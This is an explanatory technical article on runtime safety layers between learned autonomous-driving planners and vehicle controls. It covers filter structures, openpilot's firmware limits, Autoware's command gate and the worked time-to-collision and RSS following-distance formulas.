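# Safety layers between learned driving planners and vehicle controls

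## From a learned driving plan to the vehicle's controls: what a mediator is

An automated car turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake requests many times a second. In many designs, a neural network makes some or all of the decisions in between. The network learns from recorded human driving or by trial and error in simulation, and it handles traffic that engineers would find hard to describe in rules. Its failures are rare, but some are basic. According to *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a driving network with a strong benchmark score may still run a red light or brake too late behind the car in front.

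A mediator is a component between the learned planner and the car's actuators, the devices that steer the wheels, drive the motor and apply the brakes. It can accept, change or replace what the planner proposes. Other names for it include safety filter, safety layer, shield, guard and runtime assurance. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safety mediation layer" for a component that corrects the acceleration and steering commands of a car in a simulated roundabout. The EU project MEDIATOR addressed a different problem. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, it dealt with handing control back and forth between the human driver and the automation, depending on which was fitter to drive.

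### One control cycle

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight, dry road. Another car is ahead in the same lane, driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a gap of 45 m between their bumpers. The learned planner requests an acceleration of +1 m/s². This example doesn't specify how hard each car can brake or how long the rear car takes to respond. Every mediator has to assume values for these, and two mediators that assume different values can respond differently to the same request.

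The cycle starts when cameras, radar and, on some cars, lidar (a laser scanner) measure the surroundings. Perception software combines the measurements into a world model, an estimate of where everything is and how it moves. Here it contains the lane, the 45 m gap and a closing speed of 5 m/s.

The next stage is planning, which *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) separates into choosing a route, choosing a behaviour (follow the lane, change lanes, negotiate a junction) and planning the local motion that carries the behaviour out. A tracking controller then compares the car's actual motion with the plan and computes commands to reduce the difference. The commands travel to the actuators as messages on the car's internal network, usually a controller area network (CAN) bus. At ten cycles a second, the gap shrinks by about half a metre before the next decision. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam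 and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic systems, stresses this closed loop, in which each action changes the observations on which the next one depends.

Systems differ in how much of this chain is learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Car Path Planning and Control* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards and penalties, is used at every stage from behavioural decisions down to steering and speed control. Some networks cover almost the whole chain. TransFuser v6, which Patiño Idarraga and colleagues fitted with a guard, predicts both a path and a target speed from camera, lidar and radar data. A mediator can therefore sit at four points, and the planner's request takes a different form at each.

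In the example, the request at the manoeuvre level is "keep lane, accelerate". *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues, 2022), which describes work at Ford, places a mediator at this level. A network receives 27 numbers about its own car and up to six neighbours, and picks one of twelve manoeuvres: maintain speed, accelerate, brake or brake hard, each combined with keeping the lane or changing to the left or right. A rule-based filter then checks the gap to the relevant vehicles against their relative speed. If the gap is too small, the filter cancels the lane change, or substitutes maintaining speed, braking or hard braking according to the time left before a collision. Conventional feedback control carries out the resulting manoeuvre.

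A trajectory contains more information because it gives the car's planned positions at specific times. In the example, the car might reach 21 m/s after one second and 22 m/s after two, or it might accelerate for one second and then brake. A mediator that receives the trajectory can distinguish these two plans, even though both begin with the same +1 m/s², and can compare each planned position with the predicted position of the car ahead.

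The control command is a pair of numbers, one for speed and one for steering. The layer of Li, Zhang and colleagues acts on this command, after the tracking controller. So does the guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, which merges throttle and brake into one value between −1 (full brake) and +1 (full throttle).

The last point where a mediator can check a command is the bus message. The message contains no information about lanes or other cars, so a mediator without further inputs can check only its range, rate of change and timing. The safety layer in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), built for a full-scale test car, sits just above this point and combines checks that use information about the road with checks that don't. It caps speed at 15 km/h in initial testing and allows the car to deviate at most 0.8 m from the lane centre, which requires perception. It also limits how fast the steering command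 may change, and triggers emergency braking when the network outputs an invalid number, a camera frame fails to arrive or the CAN bus disconnects. These checks need no information about the traffic. When a mediator is closer to the actuators, fewer components can corrupt a command after the check, but the mediator has less information to judge whether hard braking is an error or is needed to avoid a collision.

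How much a mediator must handle depends on whether a human can take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, defines six levels of automation. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. Choi's *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* explains that the driver stays in charge at this level and all those below it. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather for which it was designed, and nobody has to be ready to take over. If the mediator rejects a plan at Level 2, it can alert the driver, but at Level 4 the system needs an action of its own to execute and a way to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a reasonable place.

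### A monitor plus an intervention

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reviewed methods from several branches of control engineering and found the same structure in all of them. A monitor evaluates the proposed action, and an intervention scheme determines whether to replace it, and with what. They argue that every such filter also relies, even if only implicitly, on a fallback, a safety-oriented way of driving that the mediator could switch to.

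Here x is the current state of the car and its surroundings, u is the planner's proposed action, and u* is the action the car executes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the monitor as a function φ(x, u) that equals 1 if it can verify the action as safe and 0 otherwise. An action is safe only if every state it could lead to also leaves at least one safe action available. Otherwise, the car could drive legally and without hitting anything into a position from which a crash is certain.

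A monitor of this kind may fail to verify a safe action and intervene unnecessarily, but it never passes an unsafe one. This guarantee holds only if the monitor's model covers everything the real car and traffic can do. Widening the model to ensure this causes more false interventions.

Krasowski and colleagues sort interventions by what happens to the action. The simplest scheme accepts the proposal or replaces it:

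u* = u if φ(x, u) = 1; otherwise u* = ψ(x)

The replacement ψ(x) depends only on the state, not on the proposal. If the request for +1 m/s² fails the check and ψ is a braking manoeuvre, the car brakes, even if holding its speed would have passed. Hsu and colleagues also point out that if the planner keeps proposing actions that lead out of the safe region, the mediator repeatedly overrides and releases it, and the car moves in jerks.

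Projection keeps as much of the proposal as the monitor allows:

u* = the û that minimises ‖û − u‖² among all û with φ(x, û) = 1

With a monitor that permitted at most +0.3 m/s², the car in the example would accelerate at +0.3 m/s². Similarly, in the guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, each of five traffic rules sets one upper limit on throttle, brake or steering, and the guard moves the command to the nearest point within all the limits. This projection requires a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for accelerations, but there is no obvious one between menu options such as "change lane left" and "brake hard".

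Masking removes the unsafe actions before the planner chooses:

u* = the action a with the highest score Q(x, a) among all a with φ(x, a) = 1

Here Q is the planner's own estimate of how good each action is. "Accelerate" would not be among the actions the planner could choose. The mediator must evaluate every option in advance and needs access to the planner's choice, which a network delivered as a sealed product may not offer. Fulton and Platzer derive the mask from a computer-checked proof about the car's motion, and a further monitor compares the observed motion with the equations in the proof. As long as the two match, the learner can choose only actions from the proven set. When they diverge, the proof and its guarantee no longer apply, so the algorithm lifts the restriction altogether.

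Although their formulas differ, replacement and projection both leave a proposal unchanged unless it fails the check. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) calls this logic binary and finds it in most existing filters. It also notes that researchers have studied the intervention far less than the monitor.

### Cases at the border of the definition

Automatic emergency braking has a monitor, which detects that a collision is close, and an intervention, which is full braking. When a human is driving, it is not a mediator because there is no learned planner for it to override. SAE International's taxonomy also leaves it out of the levels of automation because it acts only for a moment. The same function becomes a mediator if it sits beneath a learned planner and has authority to override the planner's throttle request. The taxonomy doesn't determine whether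 a car at Levels 3 to 5 has a mediator, because it treats crash avoidance at those levels as part of the driving system's own job, whether or not a separate component does it.

A tracking controller with limits is harder to classify. The controller of Li, Zhang and colleagues uses model predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, within the limits of how the car moves and how far the actuators can go. Those limits describe what the hardware can do and don't account for other traffic, so the controller is not a mediator. The separate layer behind it is a mediator because it enforces a distance to other vehicles.

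*A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) merges the two roles. Its learned policy picks one of nine controllers, which have different target speeds between 0 and 9 m/s and include the safety constraints. This would qualify, though according to the paper the controller with the highest target speed gives up some safety to track that speed. A hard constraint must hold for every executed action, so a condition that the optimiser can trade against speed is a strong preference instead.

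The same test excludes a safety penalty in the reward, because the penalty shapes the policy only during training. Once training ends, there is no component between the policy and the brakes. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) points out that, for driving decisions, neither a weighted penalty nor a constraint term in the training loss guarantees that the car meets the constraint at every moment. The paper's own method instead uses masking, which restricts the available actions.

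A checker that is itself a neural network still counts as a mediator if its output can stop or change a command, because the definition concerns the component's position and authority. How the checker is built determines what can be guaranteed about it, and Hsu and colleagues state plainly that some safety filters come with no guarantee. A network trained to recognise danger from examples of crashes may catch many bad plans, but it may also miss the same dangers as the planner, especially if both learned from similar data.

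Joint training also makes the planner and the mediator harder to separate. The layer in *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (2026) projects commands into limits on tyre forces and handling, and passes the training signal back through the projection to the driving policy. The layer is a mediator because it still corrects commands on the road. But the policy has learned to drive with the layer in place, so it cannot be assumed to behave the same way if the layer is removed.

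### Why the constraints sit outside the learned policy

If a penalty were enough, a mediator would be superfluous. The best-known argument that it is not enough comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. The three authors, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, split the driving policy in two:

π = π(T) ∘ π(D)

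The learned part, π(D), maps the situation to a set of "Desires", and π(T), which involves no learning, turns them into a trajectory. The test case was a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and many need to cross over. The Desires there consist of a target speed, a lateral position (one of seven, from the centre of lane 1 to the centre of lane 4 in half-lane steps) and a label for every other vehicle: give way to it, take way from it, or keep an offset.

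Each Desire becomes a cost. A "give way" label, for instance, adds a cost unless the car reaches the point where the paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. The trajectory planner then searches for the lowest-cost path of ten points, spaced 0.1 seconds apart, that satisfies two hard constraints. No point may lie off the roadway or close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time. The optimiser acts as both monitor and intervention, because it never outputs a trajectory that violates these constraints.

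The case for the split rests on a calculation. Suppose an episode, such as one attempt to overtake, ends in an accident with probability p. An accident earns a return of −r, and every other outcome earns between −1 and 1. Accidents lower the expected return by pr. If pr is far below 1, a reckless policy can have a higher expected return than a careful one, because a few more completed overtakes outweigh the crashes. The penalty r therefore has to be at least about 1/p.

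Now take the variance of the return R, which is E[R²] − (E[R])². Accidents alone contribute pr² to E[R²], and the size of E[R] is at most pr + (1 − p). Hence

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

When r is at least 1/p, the bracket is at most 2pr, so the subtracted term is at most 4p²r², which is 4p times the leading term. When accidents are rare, the subtracted term is therefore negligible and the variance is about pr², which equals 1/p at r = 1/p.

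Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target accident probability of p = 10⁻⁹ per episode. The penalty for an accident and the variance of the return are then both a billion. The standard deviation is about 32,000, while ordinary returns lie between −1 and 1. A learner would have to average about 10¹¹ episodes to estimate the expected return with a standard error of 0.1. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network in the direction that seems to raise the return, multiply this noisy quantity into every update. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a reference value for the return, but this helps little because the learner would have to estimate the baseline from the same rare accidents.

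Whatever statistical technique it uses, a learner that samples ordinary episodes also needs, on average, 1/p of them to encounter a single accident. A double-merge episode lasts about 250 steps at ten steps a second, so a billion episodes amount to roughly 800 years of driving, which looked prohibitive in 2016. Ten thousand simulators running in real time could simulate that much driving in a month, but a usable estimate requires a hundred times as many episodes, which would take them about eight years.

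The calculation depends on several premises, each of which a designer can challenge. It assumes that the learner finds out about danger only from crashes, but a reward that also reflects how close the car came to a collision gives the learner information in every episode. Hsu and colleagues cite this advantage of continuous safety measures over a signal that only records crashes. The calculation also assumes that accidents are as rare in training as on the road, but a simulator can start episodes in dangerous situations and correct for their frequency afterwards, if someone knows that frequency. Finally, a policy crashes often at the start of its training, so the problem becomes acute only as the policy approaches the target. The variance result is therefore a strong argument against training with a large penalty on a rare event, but a weaker one against learning safe behaviour at all.

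There are also reasons for outside constraints besides the variance argument. Expected return is an average over situations, so even if it is estimated perfectly, a policy that maximises it may still do something dangerous in one of them. Krasowski and colleagues add that designers can get the reward itself wrong, and that trained policies struggle in situations unlike those of their training. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) makes the same recommendation as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues without using the variance argument. It argues that data-driven controllers offer few formal guarantees, so a provable mechanism has to supply them while the system runs.

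Hsu and colleagues define the separation precisely using an ideal filter, which overrides an action only if the action would take the system out of the largest possible safe set, the set of all states from which it can still avoid failure. With this filter, an engineer could train the planner for speed and comfort alone, and the filtered system would still reach the best performance compatible with safety. Nobody can compute that filter for most real machines, so practical mediators enforce stricter limits, which cause false interventions and lost time.

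The 2016 evidence for the design itself is limited. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues presented the double merge as a demonstration with proprietary software and data, and left comparison with other methods to later work. Their hard constraints also refer to the predicted paths of other vehicles. In the car-following example, a constraint on the gap protects the car only if the gap is actually 45 m and the driver ahead brakes no harder than the mediator assumes.

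## Limits on steering, throttle and brake commands

The lowest layer of a mediator uses no information about traffic, so errors in judging the gap to another vehicle don't affect its checks. It compares each command, such as a steering torque or an acceleration, with fixed limits, the previous command and a few measurements of the car's own motion.

### Clips and rate limits

A clip bounds the size of a command. If u(k) is the request in cycle k and the permitted range runs from u_min to u_max, the clipped value is

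c(k) = min(max(u(k), u_min), u_max)

A rate limit bounds how far the output y can move in one cycle, where d is the largest permitted step:

y(k) = min(max(c(k), y(k−1) − d), y(k−1) + d)

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. At ten cycles a second, a step of 0.25 m/s² per cycle is a jerk of 2.5 m/s³. According to batpilot's *hyundai longitudinal tuning*, a set of notes from a community project, this is how quickly ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, allows braking to build up above 20 m/s. The notes give a limit of 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s.

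The table applies a range of −3.5 to +2.0 m/s² and a step of 0.25 m/s² to an invented series of requests. The output before the first cycle is +1.0 m/s².

| Cycle | Request (m/s²) | After the clip | After the rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | +6.0 | +2.0 | +1.25 |
| 3 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 4 | −8.0 | −3.5 | +0.75 |
| 5 | −8.0 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −8.0 | −3.5 | +0.25 |

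The request in cycle 2 is a glitch, and the two limits reduce it to a barely noticeable change. From cycle 4 the planner requests emergency braking, but under the same limits the output takes 18 cycles, or 1.8 seconds, to reach −3.5 m/s². A car that brakes from 20 m/s at a constant 8 m/s² stops in 25 m. With the clip alone it needs 57 m, and with both limits about 79 m. A fallback manoeuvre that assumes full braking therefore cannot be carried out if its commands pass through such a layer.

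Designers can soften this conflict by setting different limits on how fast a command can rise and fall. In openpilot's settings for General Motors cars, steering torque can rise by up to 10 units per message and fall by up to 15, with a maximum of 300. Full torque therefore takes at least 30 messages to build up and 20 to release.

Steering limits also have to change with speed. A car that follows a path of curvature κ (one divided by the radius) at speed v has a lateral acceleration of

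a = v²κ

One version of openpilot's software for Ford cars caps the requested curvature at 0.02 per metre, a circle of 50 m radius. This cap alone would permit a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² at 10 m/s but 8 m/s² at 20 m/s, close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. The software therefore also reduces how much the requested curvature may change from one command to the next as speed rises. Above 10 m/s, the request must also stay within 0.002 per metre of the curvature the car is currently following, a difference of 0.8 m/s² at 20 m/s.

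A simpler method is to fix the maximum lateral acceleration and compute the permitted curvature from it, as a_max/v². According to *openpilot 0.9.9*, a release from May 2025, the limits for Tesla cars work this way, with the same maximum lateral acceleration and lateral jerk at every speed. The release notes list the same change for Ford, Nissan and some Toyota cars.

Published values for lateral jerk vary. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* lists a target of 0.1 g/s for safe cornering and a value of 0.5 g/s (about 4.9 m/s³) from UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment. It also rates jerk as a poor measure of danger during driving, because jerk rises only after somebody reacts. A jerk limit restricts sharp steering commands whether they come from a fault or an attempt to avoid a crash.

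### The firmware between openpilot and the car

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. It runs on a small device that owners fit to an ordinary car, where it replaces the built-in lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it at all times.

In openpilot, a neural network decides the steering. *openpilot 0.10* explains that the network also controls speed in "Experimental" mode, while "Chill" mode still uses a conventional rule for following the car ahead. That release also removed the model predictive controller that turned the network's predictions into a feasible trajectory, except for speed in Chill mode. *openpilot 0.11*, from 2026, uses a driving network trained entirely in a simulator that is itself a neural network. These changes leave less hand-written code between the network and the car,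 so more depends on the safety layer below.

openpilot's safety layer runs on the panda, a separate microcontroller that connects the main computer to the car's CAN bus. The safety code is part of *opendbc*, comma's library for communicating with cars. After the panda starts, it can't transmit until the main computer selects a safety mode, which determines the messages and values allowed for that make of car.

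The firmware also blocks most control messages unless a variable named controls_allowed is true. The driver sets it to true by switching on cruise control. On Hyundai cars where openpilot controls the speed, *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common* shows that the variable becomes true when the driver releases the "set" or "resume" button and false when the driver presses "cancel". Pressing the brake must always set it to false immediately. Pressing the accelerator can also set it to false. If the driver has chosen to keep openpilot engaged in that case, the firmware blocks acceleration and braking commands while the accelerator is pressed.

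Once permission is granted, the firmware checks the commanded values. On Ford cars, it accepts accelerations between −3.5 and +2.0 m/s². It discards messages outside this range instead of clipping them, so the software on the main computer has to keep its commands within the range. The lower bound comes from ISO 15622. openpilot's controller for General Motors cars has a lower bound of −4 m/s² because it may need extra braking downhill, but the planner keeps the average over two seconds above −3.5 m/s². For harder braking, openpilot relies on the car's own automatic emergency braking, and the Ford firmware blocks any message that would disable it.

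In the car-following example, the firmware sends the learned planner's requested command of +1 m/s² because it lies within the range and the driver has switched the system on. The firmware would send the same command if the gap were 5 m instead of 45 m.

The steering limits come from ISO 11270, the standard for lane-keeping assistance. According to comma's documentation page *Safety*, these limits mean that the system needs 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car 1 m sideways. If the lateral acceleration were constant during that time, it would be

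a = 2 × 1 m / (0.9 s)² ≈ 2.5 m/s²

This is about a quarter of gravitational acceleration. After 0.9 seconds, the car would also be moving sideways at 2.2 m/s. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on each side, so it would be across the line. If the driver responded after 1.5 seconds instead, the deviation would be 2.8 m. The 0.9-second figure describes the car's motion, and whether it gives a driver enough time depends on how quickly drivers notice and correct a steering fault.

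comma tests the firmware more strictly than the rest of openpilot. The tests must execute every line of the safety code, and automated tools check it against MISRA C, a set of programming rules for critical software. A mutation test then introduces deliberate errors and checks that the other tests catch them. This is feasible because, as *openpilot 0.11* points out, the safety checks are threshold comparisons, so testing around each boundary is enough. Nobody could test the driving network in this way. The tests establish that the code enforces its thresholds, but the choice of thresholds needs separate evidence.

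### Sensor faults and the steering unit's own limits

A layer that ignores traffic still depends on measurements of the car. Speed matters most because the permitted curvature depends on v². If the firmware received a speed of 10 m/s while the car was travelling at 20 m/s, it would permit four times the intended lateral acceleration.

The Ford firmware reads the speed from two sources and withdraws permission if they differ by more than 2 m/s. It also checks counters, quality flags and most checksums in the incoming messages to detect data that is corrupted, repeated or marked as unreliable. The speed comparison can still miss an error of 2 m/s. If the true speed were 20 m/s and the reading 18 m/s, the permitted lateral acceleration would be 23% too high. The comparison would also not detect an error that affects both sources equally.

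openpilot also depends on a limit in the car's power-steering unit, whose motor can apply more torque to the steering wheel than a person can resist. Manufacturers therefore build the unit to the highest integrity level in ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in cars. The panda does not meet that level. The unit accepts a specific kind of message for driver assistance and limits the resulting torque, usually according to speed. comma's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* tells developers to use only these messages, and describes the panda's limits as an extra layer on top of the car's own protection.

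Many cars also have a parking mode, in which the steering unit applies much more torque because steering is heavy at low speed. Some hobbyists have used this mode on the road by sending the unit a false speed of about 5 mph. When comma tried this with a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, the tester thought the car was going to roll over. An external limiter could try to limit the steering rate using the car's angle sensor, but manufacturers did not design that sensor for safety-critical use, and it can fail in many ways. The steering unit can instead limit the rate based on how it drives its own motor. A software limit on the CAN bus is therefore much stronger evidence of safety when the steering unit still enforces its own limits.

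### comma's claim that safety does not depend on the network

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* concludes that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network". Functional safety concerns dangers caused by malfunctioning electronics. comma accepts that the network may drive badly, but treats this as a quality problem. It therefore invites developers to change the driving model freely, as long as they leave the panda code and driver monitoring alone.

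Every command must pass through the panda, whose code is independent of the network. The panda blocks commands that would change the car's path too quickly for the driver to react. The argument also assumes that the driver is paying attention, notices when the car is going wrong, and brakes or steers. The system then stops acting, which is safe because the driver is in control. If all of this holds, the driver can prevent any harm that the network's output could cause.

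There is good evidence that the firmware is independent, provided that nobody modifies it. *Safety* requires modified versions of openpilot to keep and pass all the safety tests, and comma bans violators from its servers. The limits on sudden movement also have a clear basis, but whether they are adequate depends on how fast the driver reacts.

The premise about attention carries much more of the weight, because limits on sudden changes don't prevent gradual errors. Suppose that the planner in the car-following example keeps requesting +1 m/s² while the car ahead stays at 15 m/s. The gap closes when

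5t + t²/2 = 45

so the cars collide after 5.7 seconds. At ten commands a second, the firmware would approve 57 requests in a row, each of them within its limits. A driver able to brake at 8 m/s² would have to be braking by 5.1 seconds. That is plenty of time for someone who is watching the road and very little for someone who looks up from a phone after four seconds.

openpilot tries to keep the driver attentive with a camera-based monitor that gives an alert when it detects distraction. The monitor is part of openpilot's ordinary software, outside the panda firmware. The claim about functional safety therefore holds only in a narrow sense. The panda can enforce its limits without help from the rest of openpilot, but the driver's attention, which the argument also needs, depends partly on software that the panda doesn't check. *Safety* itself calls driver alertness necessary but not sufficient.

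The last premise is that, in a Level 2 system, "doing nothing is always a safe option". This depends on a driver who is ready to take over and has time to do so. If the steering torque disappears in the middle of a bend, the car starts to leave its lane. comma's requirements for adding new cars addressed this case by giving the driver at least one second before the car deviated significantly.

The premise that a driver can intervene is false for a driverless car. In the car-following example, a car that stopped sending commands and held its speed would hit the car ahead after nine seconds. In a bend of 400 m radius at 20 m/s, a car whose wheels straightened would be 1 m off its path after 1.4 seconds. The standards behind the limits are also written for cars with a driver. According to the abstract of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), ISO 11270 covers systems that support a driver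 on highways and similar roads, and that driver always remains responsible for safe operation. A driverless car that adopted the same numbers would be using limits chosen to let a person intervene.

### A gate for vehicles without a driver

Autoware is open-source software for automated vehicles. Its last component before the vehicle interface, described in Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate*, receives commands from the planning software, a remote operator and an emergency handler. It selects one of these sources and then limits the selected command.

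The limits cover speed, acceleration, jerk, lateral acceleration, lateral jerk, steering angle, steering rate, and the difference between the requested and current steering angles. For most limits, engineers enter values at several speeds, and the gate interpolates between them. A separate set of limits applies while the vehicle changes from manual or remote control to automated driving, when the old and new commands may differ sharply.

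According to the documentation, the gate is meant to remove abnormal values, not to make the ride comfortable. It publishes a signal whenever it changes a command, and frequent signals suggest that the controller needs tuning. Limits that are too strict also cause problems. In a vehicle with ordinary pedals, a tight jerk limit at low speed slows the change from brake to accelerator, so the vehicle may roll backwards on a hill.

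*Lateral limitation filter by twist_filter*, an earlier change to Autoware, added limits on lateral acceleration and jerk because failures in the localisation software, which works out the vehicle's position, had led to sudden movements. An existing limit on lateral acceleration had bugs. The new limits made the movements gentler but did not correct the error in the estimated position.

Autoware also handles missing commands differently from openpilot. It specifies about 33 control messages a second on */control/command/control_cmd*. If they arrive too rarely for the vehicle's current speed, the vehicle must perform an emergency stop. A separate monitor warns when the rate falls below five messages a second and reports an error when it falls below one a second or when no message arrives for a full second. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 20 m in that second, so this monitor can detect a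 failed controller but is too slow to be the only protection.

When nobody is at the wheel, stopping is a better default than sending no commands, but it can be dangerous, for example in the fast lane of a motorway with another vehicle close behind. The gate receives no information about surrounding vehicles, so it cannot detect when an emergency stop would cause a collision.

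## Following distances and traffic law as constraints

A mediator that receives the positions and speeds of other vehicles can judge a command by how close it brings the car to them. The simplest measure is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speeds. For a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f, it is

TTC = gap / (v_r − v_f)

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, and it is infinite if the rear car is not faster. In the car-following example, it is 45 m divided by 5 m/s, or 9 seconds. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) takes critical values of 1.25, 1.5 and 4 seconds from earlier research. A check using any of these values would allow the planner's request for +1 m/s². If the planner kept accelerating, even the 4-second threshold would not be reached for another 2.4 seconds,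 when the gap would be down to 30 m.

Time to collision (TTC) gives no warning, at any threshold, when the rear vehicle is no faster than the one ahead. Two cars driving at 20 m/s with a gap of 10 m have an infinite TTC, but if the front car brakes hard and the rear car brakes equally hard half a second later, the rear car uses up all 10 m. Laughter found that the rear vehicle was no faster in 51% of 745,540 records of one vehicle following another on a Chinese expressway. Laughter calculated that 7.6% of these cases would end in a collision if the front vehicle braked at 6 m/s² and the rear one braked equally hard a second later. That percentage depends on the assumed braking and response time.

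A danger score based on TTC can also change abruptly. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) took a collision from the DeepAccident dataset and shifted one car's path sideways in small steps. The score dropped from 1 to 0 between two paths 2 cm apart. Sensors rarely locate another car that precisely, so a mediator using this score could alternate between accepting and rejecting the same plan.

### The RSS safe distance

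Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of formal driving rules, replaces the assumption of constant speed with a worst case. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) requires the rear car to leave enough room to avoid a collision if the front car suddenly brakes at b_f, the hardest braking that the rule considers. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ. It then brakes at b_r, a rate it can reliably achieve, until it stops.

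For the example, let ρ be 0.5 s, a 2 m/s², b_r 4 m/s² and b_f 8 m/s². The safe distance has four parts:

| Part | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel at its initial speed while responding | v_r ρ | 10.0 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½aρ² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r | 55.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | v_f² / 2b_f | 14.1 m |

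Together they give

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_r − v_f² / 2b_f = 51.3 m

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The formula compares only the points where the cars stop. This is enough if the rear car brakes more gently than the front car, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or at the end. If the rear car brakes harder, the gap can be smallest while both cars are still moving, and the formula can give too short a distance. With the two braking rates in the example swapped, it gives 9.7 m, but the gap shrinks by 11.25 m before it starts to widen. Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Protected*, cite earlier work by Sidorenko and colleagues that derives separate formulas for the two cases.

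The actual gap of 45 m is 6.3 m too short, so RSS requires a reaction called the proper response. During the response time after the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at up to a. After that, it must brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again. If both cars had been holding their speeds, the gap fell below 51.3 m about 1.3 seconds ago. The half-second response time has therefore expired, and the mediator has to replace +1 m/s² with −4 m/s² or less. If the car ahead stays at 15 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² for four control cycles is enough to restore the safe distance.

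The verdict is sensitive to the parameters. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change | Required gap | Verdict at 45 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 m | Brake |
| Response time 0.2 s | 42.0 m | Accept |
| Response time 1 s | 67.4 m | Brake |
| No acceleration while responding | 45.9 m | Brake |
| Own braking 5 m/s² | 40.3 m | Accept |
| Front car's braking 6 m/s² | 46.6 m | Brake |
| Front car's braking 5 m/s² | 42.9 m | Accept |

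### Sideways movement, priority and hidden road users

The lateral rule follows the same pattern. Two cars must be far enough apart that a small margin remains if they accelerate towards each other sideways during the response time and then brake sideways until neither is drifting. With lateral acceleration and braking of 1 m/s², a response time of 0.5 s and a margin of 0.1 m, two cars driving straight need 0.6 m between them, or 1.2 m if one is drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s. RSS measures these distances relative to the lane, so following a bend does not count as moving sideways.

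A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, since cars may drive side by side in separate lanes or follow one another in the same lane. The proper response is to brake when a car closes in on the one ahead, as in the example, and to stop the sideways movement when a car alongside begins to drift over. When the other driver fails to respond properly, the automated car must also take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident.

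At junctions, RSS gives one route priority over another. A car on the minor road is at a safe distance if it could accelerate for the response time, then brake and still stop before the main road, in which case traffic on the main road may drive on normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also hold that "right of way is given, not taken", so even a car with a green light must brake for one stuck in the junction if it has room to do so.

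Buildings, parked cars and other traffic hide road users from the sensors. RSS requires a car to allow for a road user in every hidden spot, moving at up to a reasonable speed. Without a cap on that speed, a car could never pull out past a building, because a hidden car might always be approaching fast enough to hit it. RSS also lets a car assume that hidden drivers have kept their own safe distances. Otherwise, it would have to leave room for a stationary vehicle hidden just beyond the car ahead. At 30 m/s, that would require a gap of 45 m even with braking at 10 m/s², which is more than drivers usually leave on a motorway. The assumption can fail if the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment. The car behind may then hit the stationary vehicle, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly responsible.

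A mediator can apply these constraints quickly because it computes a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each road user. A car that obeys the strictest limit also obeys the others.

### What RSS guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always responds properly never hits the car ahead, as long as that car neither brakes harder than b_f nor reverses. They also prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules. The proofs use induction over time. Starting from a safe distance, the proper response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped, and the argument then repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to confirm the result for cars following one another.

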